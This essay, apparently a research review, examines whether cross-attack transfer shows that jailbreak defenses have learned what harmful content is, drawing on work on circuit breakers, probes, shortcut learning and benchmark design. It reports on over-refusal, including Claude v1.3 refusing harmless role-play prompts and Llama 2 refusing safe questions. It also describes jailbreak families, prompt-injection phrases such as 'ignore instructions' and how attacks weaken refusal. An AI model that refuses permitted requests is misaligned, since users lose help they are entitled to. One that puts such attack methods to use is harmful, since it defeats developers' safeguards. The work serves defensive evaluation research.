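# What cross-attack transfer does and does not show about whether a jailbreak defense has learned harmfulness

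## Jailbreak defenses and the claim that they learn harmfulness

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of their abilities from huge amounts of text, and some of those abilities could help people do harm. Developers therefore train the models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway, and a jailbreak defense is anything a developer adds to prevent that.

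Users keep inventing new jailbreaks, so nobody can train a defense on all of them. Researchers fit a defense on some attacks and test it on others. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the strength of selected components inside several models, using only 60 harmful and 60 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts came in three forms, and the test covered nine, six of them new to the defense. With the defense, OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rejected 97% of attack prompts, up from 43%. Cross-attack transfer means success on new kinds of attack. Whether it shows that a defense has learned what harmful content is depends on whether the old and new attacks share anything besides a harmful aim, and on what "learning harmfulness" means.

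### Requests and wrappers

Suppose a bakery forbids its chatbot to reveal the recipe for the house cake. A customer asks for the recipe, and the chatbot declines. The customer then asks for a bedtime story in which a retired baker recites the recipe to a grandchild. The request is the same, and the story is its wrapper. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the general case, in which an attacker who wants an answer to a prompt P submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds only if the response to P′ answers P. For example, if the attacker wanted instructions for a bomb and the model explains how to make a bath bomb, the attack has failed.

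Most known attacks fall into five families:

- Optimized suffixes are strings of characters, often gibberish, that a search algorithm finds and the attacker appends to the request. The best known method is GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.
- Role-play and persuasion put the request inside a fiction, a persona or an argument for answering.
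- Encodings and translation put the request into a cipher, computer code or another language.
- Prefilled answers supply the opening words of the model's own reply, which the model then continues.
- Multi-turn conversations approach the forbidden content by degrees.

The attack families overlap in practice. *WildTeaming at Scale*, a 2024 study of real chat logs, found about 5,700 distinct clusters of jailbreak tactics and an average of six tactics per prompt. An attack that is new to a defense can therefore include tactics the defense was trained on.

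### What defenses act on

Refusal training is the oldest approach. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples or human preferences so that it declines harmful requests.

Other defenses change the model's internal representations. As a model processes and generates text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text. A defense can alter these numbers permanently by fine-tuning the model, or correct them during each answer. Obidov and colleagues' method is a defense of this kind.

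A classifier is a separate filter that doesn't change the model. It takes the user's prompt, the model's response or both as input, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A probe is a very small classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of text. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. Deployed systems use probes and larger classifiers together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a larger classifier.

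### Scores and benchmarks

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a forbidden behavior y and N attack prompts x₁ to x_N as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's response and c is a judge, usually another language model, that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behavior and 0 if not. The number depends on choices that have nothing to do with the defense. With the cruder judges of earlier work, which searched responses for set phrases, Mazeika and colleagues could move the ASR by up to 30% just by changing how much text the model generated.

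A defense can also achieve a low ASR by refusing everything. When Obidov and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to OpenChat-3.5 with the same 120 prompts, the model rejected 99.6% of attacks, more than with their own method, but it let through only 10.8% of ordinary harmless prompts. Any claim about transfer therefore needs to include the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the defense blocks or flags.

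Over-refusal is the related fault of refusing harmless requests, especially those that look harmful. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give the example "Where can I buy a can of coke?" in *XSTest*. An early version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their safe prompts, which they attributed to oversensitivity to particular words. A model with this oversensitivity may well stop many new attacks, since they often contain the same words.

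Classifiers and probes usually give a score, and whoever runs them picks the threshold for blocking. AUROC evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A filter with a high AUROC can still be useless where harm is rare. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a filter that catches every harmful conversation but has a 1% false positive rate raises about ten false alarms for every true one.

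Four collections of prompts recur in this research. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors and a standard procedure for attacking models with them. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has about 500 harmful requests worded as plain instructions and about 500 harmful strings that a model should not produce. WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, has 262,000 prompt-response pairs covering harmful and benign requests, each with and without a jailbreak-style wrapper. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

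### Three senses of learning harmfulness

A defense might recognize a harmful request, recognize a harmful response, or act on that recognition by refusing or stopping. It can have some of these abilities without having all of them. "Recognize" here means only that some signal, in the defense's output or inside the model, reliably differs between harmful and harmless text.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. Both models received the same harmful request, but only the second gave a harmful response. Across 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven open models, the prompt's label matched the response's label 50.46% of the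 time. That figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because two of the four prompt sources label attempts to override an application's instructions "malicious" even if they seek nothing harmful. Most of the disagreement comes from malicious prompts that received safe responses. Still, of 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model and only 18 drew one from all seven, so a prompt's label is a poor predictor of which model will respond harmfully.

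A response can also be hard to judge without its request. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to answer in coded language that a classifier that read only the output did not flag. They replaced that classifier with one that reads the prompt and response together.

Recognizing that a request is harmful is also separate from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) located one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in a model's activations. Each direction is a pattern of numbers that can be stronger or weaker. Strengthening the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing how models interpreted the instructions. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal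 but leave the harmfulness signal in place.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. As the model read the prompt, a role-play attack kept the harmfulness signal but suppressed refusal, an attack that rewords the request did the reverse, and one that hides the request in computer code suppressed both. These differences complicate the reading of any transfer result, because a defense could stop the role-play attack just by tying refusal more tightly to a harmfulness signal the model already had. It would then have learned to act on harmfulness without learning anything new about what harmfulness is.

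### Policies and disputed cases

Whether content counts as harmful depends on the policy, and policies differ. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five safety policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The share judged unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a couple embracing. Policies also change. OpenAI used to base refusals on what the prompt asked for. Under the revision that *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes, the test is whether the answer would meaningfully facilitate wrongdoing, and models now give a general answer to some requests they once refused outright.

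In HarmBench, what counts as harmful depends on policy. Mazeika and colleagues worked from the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, and 100 of their 510 behaviors involve reproducing copyrighted text. These have little in common with weapons or harassment except that policies prohibit them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, gives a policy that lists attempted jailbreaks as a separate category of unsafe input. Under that policy, a classifier that flags jailbreak wrappers is working as intended, even if it cannot tell whether the request inside is harmful.

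The same report has a "Controversial" tier for content whose harm depends on context or on whom one asks. The amount of disagreement depends on the prompts. Mishra and colleagues' two human annotators agreed on 92.57% of 1,050 responses. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose prompts on which a classifier they had trained was unsure, and their annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The annotators' labels matched those of the original dataset on 72% of prompts, with the mismatches concentrated among adversarial prompts. A defense that reproduced the new labels perfectly would score 72% against the original ones.

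Some of this disagreement is error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives cases in which annotators disagreed over a safe response to an unsafe prompt, although the task was to judge the response. Annotators also disagree because the policy is unclear, for instance about hypothetical scenarios, or because they hold different values, for instance about sexual content. *PluriHarms* (2026) objects to the common practice of averaging such differences away as noise. In a transfer test, a difference of a few points between two defenses on contested prompts may come from the labels.

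### The circuit-breaker argument and mismatched generalization

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains the most explicit argument that a defense can get past the wrapper to the harm itself. It introduces circuit breakers, a method that retrains a model to disrupt its own activations when it begins a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues argue that a model has to pass through internal states that represent a harmful answer in order to write one. A wrapper changes how the model reaches those states, but they hold that the representation itself is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". A defender who disrupts the states would therefore not need to foresee the attacks, only to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs. If this is right, we should expect such a defense to transfer to unseen attacks, and a defense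 that does transfer has plausibly learned to respond to harmful content.

The evidence so far only partly supports the premise about representations. In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, the role-play and rewording attacks looked different while the model read the prompt, but both clustered with ordinary harmful output once it was writing the answer. The attack through computer code instead occupied a separate region, with weaker signals of both harm and refusal. This is one attack out of three, and the analysis covers a small set of directions, but this kind of exception is incompatible with the argument.

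A defense can also stop many kinds of attack without containing any marker of harm. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a defense that tracks how widely the model spreads its attention over the text during an answer, and damps the updates of a single layer when the spread becomes unusual for that prompt. They state that this signal is not a label of harmfulness. The defense still stopped, on average, 97% or more of attacks from seven families on two of their main test models. Those models had already been through safety training, which may be where the recognition of harm came from. If so, the transfer is very little evidence of what the defense itself learned, as opposed to what the model already had.

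In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave two explanations for jailbreaks, both of which are reasons to expect less from safety training. The first is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from far more text, and more varied text, than its safety training covers, so it can understand and follow some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as text characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in Base64. The more capable GPT-4 could, and in one version of the test it gave harmful answers to about a third of 32 prompts. The second explanation is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions and continue text fluently conflicts with training to refuse. A model may then comply with a request that it has, in some sense, recognized as harmful.

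Wei and colleagues' results for Anthropic's Claude v1.3 show how a defense can look general within one family of attacks. The strongest role-play attack succeeded on 75% of prompts against GPT-4 and on none against Claude. But Claude also refused a harmless control question in the same role-play wrappers, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the wrapper. At least one of the other attacks worked on Claude for each of the 32 harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data or internals, so their explanation remained a hypothesis consistent with the models' behavior.

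Zou and colleagues accept that refusal training is fragile but argue that circuit breakers avoid this problem because they act on the model's representation of the output. But circuit breakers also learn from a finite set of examples, and a capable model can express the same harmful content in languages, codes and formats missing from that set. The disagreement is over whether the model represents all these versions alike.

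## What a transfer result can and cannot distinguish

Old and new attacks usually share more than a harmful aim, and a success rate alone doesn't show which shared feature the defense responded to. Image recognition researchers encountered the same problem earlier, and they use the term "shortcut learning" for cases where a model relies on an unintended feature.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Its example is a small neural network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons are in the other two. The stars also cover more pixels. A network could classify every picture correctly by shape, size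 or position, so its accuracy on test pictures with the same regularities wouldn't show which rule it used. This network had learned to use position, and its accuracy dropped to chance when Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and position.

If the test had varied only the size of the shapes, a network that counted pixels would have failed, but this network would have passed because position would still have given the answer. A new test can exclude only the shortcuts that fail on it. New jailbreak wrappers break any rule that depends on the exact wording of the old ones, so good transfer excludes simple memorization, but it doesn't exclude rules based on something that the old and new wrappers share.

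A defense that generalizes very widely could still be using a shortcut. Image networks confidently label some abstract patterns "guitar", including many that look nothing like a guitar to people. Those networks have generalized far beyond their training pictures, in a direction nobody intended. Geirhos and colleagues also describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall color, despite having poor color vision, but were actually smelling the paint. They conclude that we shouldn't credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This is a rule about evidence, and they add that networks can certainly acquire such abilities.

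### Two filters and four kinds of prompt

The bakery chatbot example shows how a test can miss a shortcut. The cake recipe is the forbidden request, and a question about opening hours is the harmless one. A user can make either request directly or inside the bedtime story. One filter might block any request for the recipe, while another might block any bedtime story.

| Prompt | Correct decision | Recipe filter | Story filter |
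|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, asked plainly | allow | allows | allows |
| Recipe, inside a story | block | blocks | blocks |
| Recipe, asked plainly | block | blocks | allows |
| Opening hours, inside a story | allow | allows | blocks |

A test made up of wrapped harmful prompts and plain harmless ones covers only the first two rows, and both filters score 100% on it. On both remaining rows, the recipe filter is right and the story filter is wrong.

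A larger test of the same kind wouldn't help. Let H be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let W be 1 for a wrapped prompt and 0 for a plain one. Suppose a filter computes aH + bW and blocks when the result exceeds one half. In the first two rows H and W are always equal, so the score is (a + b)H and the results depend only on a + b. The recipe filter has a = 1 and b = 0, and the story filter has a = 0 and b = 1, so both get the same results.

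Testing on a new attack family doesn't show whether a defense has learned harmfulness if the new prompts are all harmful requests wrapped in another format. If the attacker switches from stories to poems, a filter that blocks stories fails, but a filter that blocks anything unlike an ordinary customer question still stops 100% of the attacks.

Both missing rows matter because they catch different mistakes. A filter that blocks recipe requests and all stories handles the plain recipe request correctly and errs only on the story about opening hours. A filter that blocks the recipe only inside a story gets that story right but lets the plain recipe request through. Of the four standard prompt collections, only WildJailbreak includes wrapped harmless prompts. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that fills all four cells.

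### Rival explanations of good transfer

Real defenses could use more shortcuts than the story filter could. There are at least six alternatives to the explanation that a defense has learned harmfulness.

**Shared wrapper features.** Wrappers that look different can share the same parts. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks largely recombine tactics from old ones. They extracted 16,901 tactics from 32 attack papers and compressed these into a dictionary of about 397 basic ones. On average, five to seven basic tactics were enough to reconstruct a tactic from an attack published after the dictionary's cutoff date. A defense that has learned the basic tactics could therefore stop many "unseen" attacks without having learned harmfulness.

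The overlap extends to the model's activations. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured the average change that each type of wrapper makes to a model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model answered prompts with other wrappers. On Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, this cut the success rate of previously successful attacks from 100% to about 2%, compared with 66% for a random change of the same size. When they removed the component along the model's harmfulness direction from the subtracted change, the success rate was 48%. Much of the shared effect on this model therefore involves harmfulness, though some of it doesn't. On another model, MPT 7B, the success rate was below 7% with or without the harmfulness component, so transfer there depended very little on harmfulness as they measured it. They caution that a single direction may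 not capture everything the model represents about harm.

Prompts from the same dataset tend to resemble each other in format and tone. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier on a model's activations to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Most of the datasets held only malicious prompts or only benign ones, so a classifier that recognizes the source can often infer the label from it. Fomin points out that earlier work on activation probes held out types of attack but drew the training and test prompts from the same datasets. A classifier could pass such a test partly by recognizing formatting, so Fomin holds out whole datasets.

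A defense's training data may even include the test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten safety classifiers and found a performance gap of 57.2 percentage points between public benchmark prompts and new ones. The study's suggested explanations are benchmark prompts in the training data and overfitting to the benchmarks.

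**Topic words.** Certain words are associated with harmful requests whatever the wrapper. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. A filter that reacts to the word "shoplifting" will transfer to every wrapper that leaves the word intact, but it will also flag the shop owner. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes how such filters arise in defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Phrases like "ignore instructions" are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones, so training rewards a model for detecting the phrase, whether or not it can assess the threat.

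A defense that reads the model's answers doesn't depend on the wrapper's wording, but it can still detect the format of the answers instead of their harmfulness. Many attackers want instructions, and instructions look alike. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a detector that scores answers by their word frequencies and found that it mostly tracked instructional style. The detector gave false alarms on harmless explanations and could miss harmful content that wasn't written as steps. One of its heavily weighted features was "url_0", apparently a leftover from data processing. A defense can also use the answer's opening as a cue, since several kinds of attack get the model to start with an agreeable phrase. This is a problem for the circuit-breaker argument, which relies on harmful answers having a common internal representation, because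 some of what they have in common may be format.

**Broad refusal.** Fomin tested Deepset's prompt-injection detector, which caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. Overblocking this extreme is obvious from the false positive rate. Milder overblocking may not show up if the harmless test prompts are all ordinary questions, because a defense can allow those and still refuse harmless requests in role-play wrappers, as Claude v1.3 did.

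A defense may appear to transfer to unseen attacks because those attacks rarely work even without it. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. The median method succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model, and 4% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. If an attack fails 96% of the time with no defense in place, a useless defense will appear to stop 96% of attempts. Transfer results therefore mean little without the attack's success rate on the undefended model. Even an attack that works well on that model may be a weak test of the defense if nobody has adapted the attack to it.

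### An illustration in probabilities

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much each kind of result should count. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 0.30 to "the defense learned harm" and 0.70 to "the defense relies on a shared artifact", such as a feature common to many wrappers. If the defense learned harm, the evaluator expects it to transfer to a new attack family with probability 0.9. If it relies on a shared artifact, the probability is 0.6, because the new family may well contain the artifact too. The defense is tested and transfers. The probability that it learned harm is now

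(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

The success was only 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so it moves the estimate by nine points.

Next the evaluator sends harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers and checks that the defense lets them through. A defense that learned harm should pass this control with probability 0.8, allowing for some excess caution about odd prompts. A defense that relies on a wrapper artifact should pass with probability 0.1. If the defense passes, the estimate becomes

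(0.39 × 0.8) / (0.39 × 0.8 + 0.61 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84.

If it fails, the estimate falls to about 0.13.

More transfer tests are a poor substitute for a control. Even if each new family counted as independent evidence, the evaluator would need six successes to raise the estimate to 0.83, roughly what one success and one control achieve together. But the families aren't independent. If the defense succeeded on the first family because of a shared artifact, the second probably contains the same artifact, so each further success is weaker evidence for "learned harm" than the one before. If the attacks are weak, more tests would leave the estimate near 0.30, because the defense would appear to succeed under either hypothesis.

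The figure of 0.1 assumes that the artifact is in the wrapper, but the defense may react to topic words instead. It would then let through a wrapped question about opening hours as readily as a true detector of harm would. Both kinds of defense would pass the control with a probability of about 0.8, so passing it leaves the estimate at 0.39. To test for topic words, the evaluator needs harmless prompts that contain them, like the shop owner's question.

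The calculation also treats the two hypotheses as mutually exclusive. A real defense can respond partly to harm and partly to artifacts, and the evaluator then wants to know how much each contributes.

### Success on one new distribution and failure on the next

Domain generalization research studies how models perform on data that differ systematically from their training data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test on such data can reveal a shortcut only if the data change the relationship between the shortcut and the correct answer in a way that hurts a model relying on the shortcut.

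Testing a model on new data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data, as two medical cases show. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize particular hospitals, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for collapsed lungs that had learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Scans from a new hospital might not expose this shortcut, because doctors there use chest tubes too, unless they included patients who had not yet been treated.

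Jailbreak wrappers may resemble the chest tube more than the metal token. They accompany harmful requests in every attack family because their purpose is to get those requests past a refusal. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes data that introduce new features from data in which an old correlation changes or reverses. A new attack family mostly introduces new features, whereas harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers change the correlation between wrappers and harmfulness.

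*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used three sets of colored digits in which color strongly predicts the label, with the correlation reversed in the third set. Standard methods kept high accuracy on the first two sets and did badly on the third. Adding a fourth set with the usual correlation left a wide gap between the worst and the typical result, while adding one with the reversed correlation instead made the gap much smaller. Adding another attack family without harmless controls is like adding another set with the usual correlation.

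Benchmark results can understate the harm that shortcuts do. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that careful ordinary training did as well as methods designed for generalization on seven datasets built to test it, which could suggest that shortcuts rarely do much harm in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that most of the popular benchmarks never change the shortcuts in a harmful way, so a model that exploits every correlation in its training data does well on them. Averages can also hide the harm. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* found coherent subsets of standard test data on which the usual link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data does not hold. An average attack success rate over many attack families could likewise hide one family that gets through.

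A defense may also do well on one new attack family and badly on the next because its training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on ordinary test data. These models may behave quite differently on other data, and arbitrary details of training determine which one it produces.

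Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit them equally well. Two such fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The incomplete bakery test has the same defect because it determines a + b but not a or b individually.

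The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point and order of training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy that did better than the others on one kind of corruption didn't reliably do better on another. Among 100 language models trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, accuracy was about equal, but some models relied on gender stereotypes about professions far more than others.

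Despite these results, robustness to one change can be related to robustness to another. A larger image model with more training data beat the first one on every corruption that D'Amour and colleagues listed. The lack of correlation appeared among copies trained with a single procedure. For jailbreak defenses, this means that testing one trained copy on one new attack family is an unreliable way to predict how the defense will do on the next. Retraining the defense with several seeds would show how unreliable that prediction is.

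D'Amour and colleagues also describe contrastive tests, which modify individual examples and check whether the model's output changes when it shouldn't. Comparing matched prompts is one such test. Cross-attack transfer is measured as an average over a changed distribution, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that such averages can hide finer patterns.

### What failed transfer leaves open

A new attack that gets past a defense doesn't show that the defense never learned harmfulness, because the defense may detect the harm and still fail to act on it. Luo and colleagues trained a score on Llama-3.1-8B's attention patterns to separate harmful from harmless requests. Adding jailbreak wrappers lowered the score's AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803, still far above chance. With the wrappers, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 5% to 27%. The attack success rate alone would not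 have revealed that the attention patterns still carried much of the harmfulness signal.

The score also predicted attack success poorly. Among wrapped harmful prompts, it tended to rank the successful ones below the failures (AUROC 0.220). Luo and colleagues conclude that recognizing harmful intent and predicting a successful jailbreak are different tasks, and that doing well at one doesn't show competence at the other.

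A filter may let new attacks through because its threshold is wrong, even though it still scores most harmful prompts above most harmless ones. Luo and colleagues found that when the style of the prompts changed, fixed thresholds failed well before this ranking did. A new threshold might repair such a filter without any further learning about harm.

A defense may also miss an attack because it can't read the prompt. A small filter in front of a more capable model may have the same trouble with a cipher that GPT-3.5 Turbo had with Base64. A person who recognizes fraud in English but doesn't read Finnish would miss it in a Finnish letter, despite having a concept of fraud. One check is to give the filter harmless text in the same encoding and see whether it can tell the topics apart, though for the developer the attack has succeeded whatever the cause.

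Because failed transfer has several possible causes, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from related experiments. Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes did well on familiar attack methods, but on methods left out of training, their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Ball and colleagues, whose corrections transferred between attack types, concluded that jailbreaks share a mechanism.

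Both results could be right, since predicting which attacks will succeed is a different task from stopping them. Neither result settles whether the models recognized harm. In Kirch and colleagues' experiment, every request was harmful, and the labels recorded only whether the attack worked. The task didn't require the probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so their failure on new attacks doesn't show that a harmfulness signal was missing.

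## Experiments that test a defense on attacks it was not trained on

The results of a cross-attack experiment fit in a table with a row for each training set and a column for each test family. Obidov and colleagues made a small one. For each of five models, they trained separate versions of their defense on plain harmful requests, on human-written jailbreaks and on GCG prompts, each with 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, and tested every version on all nine kinds of prompt. The version trained on plain requests rejected 96.4% of harmful prompts on average, and a version trained on all three kinds rejected 96.6%, so adding attacks to the training data made almost no difference.

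This is better evidence than most transfer results, because a defense trained on plain requests, which have no wrapper, can't have learned from them what wrappers look like. But the undefended models already rejected 71% of the test prompts, and the training used the kind of refusals each model already gave. The defense may only have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse.

Another common design leaves out one family of attacks at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies it to four families that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. In each round, the researchers kept one family out of the training and validation data, then tested on it. Their detector caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. But unlike attacks that seek harmful content, which have no single target, all four families sought the hidden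 instructions, so a detector that recognized any request for them would do this well however the request was disguised.

### How different the attacks are

Obidov and colleagues' main experiment uses six new attacks. Five search for effective strings of tokens, as GCG does, and one of these is GCG itself, run on several requests and models at once. The sixth, PAIR, uses a second language model to write a jailbreak, read the target's reply and try again.

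After training on GCG alone, the defended DeepSeek-7B rejected at least 97% of prompts from each of the five search methods but 83% of those from PAIR. The undefended model rejected only 38% of the PAIR prompts, so the defense did transfer to PAIR, though less well than to methods similar to GCG. An average over all nine kinds of prompt obscures this difference because six of the nine come from GCG or similar methods.

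### Replayed and rerun attacks

Researchers can test a defense by replaying attack prompts prepared earlier, or by rerunning the attack method on the defended model so that the prompts adapt to the defense. Obidov and colleagues did both with the version trained on plain requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rejected 98% of the prepared PAIR prompts but only 78% when PAIR ran against the defended model. The undefended model rejected 71%, so most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

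The defense held up better on the other models. Averaged over all five models, it raised the rejection rate for PAIR from 49% to 94% on prepared prompts and to 82% when PAIR could adapt. For GCG, it raised the rate from 70% to 96% and 89%, respectively. Results from replayed attacks can therefore overstate transfer by a little or a lot, and measuring the gap requires rerunning the attacks against the defended model.

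Another problem is that prompts prepared on a different model may fail simply because the two models differ. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how large such differences can be. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter language models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, using three random seeds for each dataset. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Every model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each model and prompt, they recorded the share of answers that weren't refusals, and they correlated these shares between models.

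The correlation was 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run but 0.811 between two models from different runs on the same data, hardly more than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the resulting models had a correlation of only 0.844 with each other and with the originals. They attribute this to small variations in how the hardware carries out the computations.

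Some prompts that work on one model therefore fail on a model from another pretraining run, even with no defense in place. On average, the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 7% less often on a model from another run. These were public prompts, though, and the drop could be much larger for prompts that a search algorithm has tuned to one model. A fair test should at least compare the defended model with the undefended model it came from, since the two share a pretraining run.

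The results also limit what we can infer from one model about which attacks are strongest. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a model from a different run about a quarter of the time. A defense that looks 10 points weaker against role-play than against persuasion might therefore show the opposite pattern on a model from another run.

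Chang and colleagues' automated judge missed many refusals. After checking a sample by hand, they corrected its estimate of the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. Human labels for four of the models still showed the main pattern. It is unknown whether this pattern holds for models much larger than a billion parameters.

### Training against one attack

Mazeika and colleagues built a defense called R2D2 by training a model against GCG alone. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step they drew eight, used GCG to improve them against the current version of the model, and then updated the model to make the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. They also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities. Because the attack kept adapting, the model couldn't succeed by memorizing a fixed list of suffixes.

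GCG succeeded against R2D2 5.9% of the time, the lowest rate of any model Mazeika and colleagues tested, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 also resisted every other attack better than a similar model without the defense, but the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and a related method called TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need to include several diverse attacks.

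### Circuit breakers

In 2024, Zou and colleagues instead trained their defense, called circuit breakers, on no attacks at all. They used an uncensored language model to write harmful requests and answers, and added a "retain set" of text that the defended model should still handle normally. Llama-3 refuses most harmful requests, so for that model they included some harmful answers without the requests, to train on the internal states a model reaches after an attack has got past its refusals.

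Each training step uses two copies of the model, the frozen original and the one being trained. Both process a batch of harmful text and a batch from the retain set, and the training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20.

For harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the original model's activation and h′ is the trained copy's. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the original was (3, 4). The copy starts out identical, so its loss is 1. If training moves its activation to (4, −3), the loss is 0. The maximum removes any incentive to go past a right angle. Nothing in this loss specifies what the model should write instead, and the output may become incoherent.

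For the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations,

L_r = ‖h − h′‖,

so any change counts against the copy. The total at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r,

where α sets the overall strength. At the start, all the weight is on disrupting harmful text. The weight on the retain set then rises until the two are equal at the end. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one processor.

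These losses train the model to treat two collections of text differently, without defining harm. The model can lower the loss by using any feature that reliably separates the collections, such as an instructional format.

### The attack results

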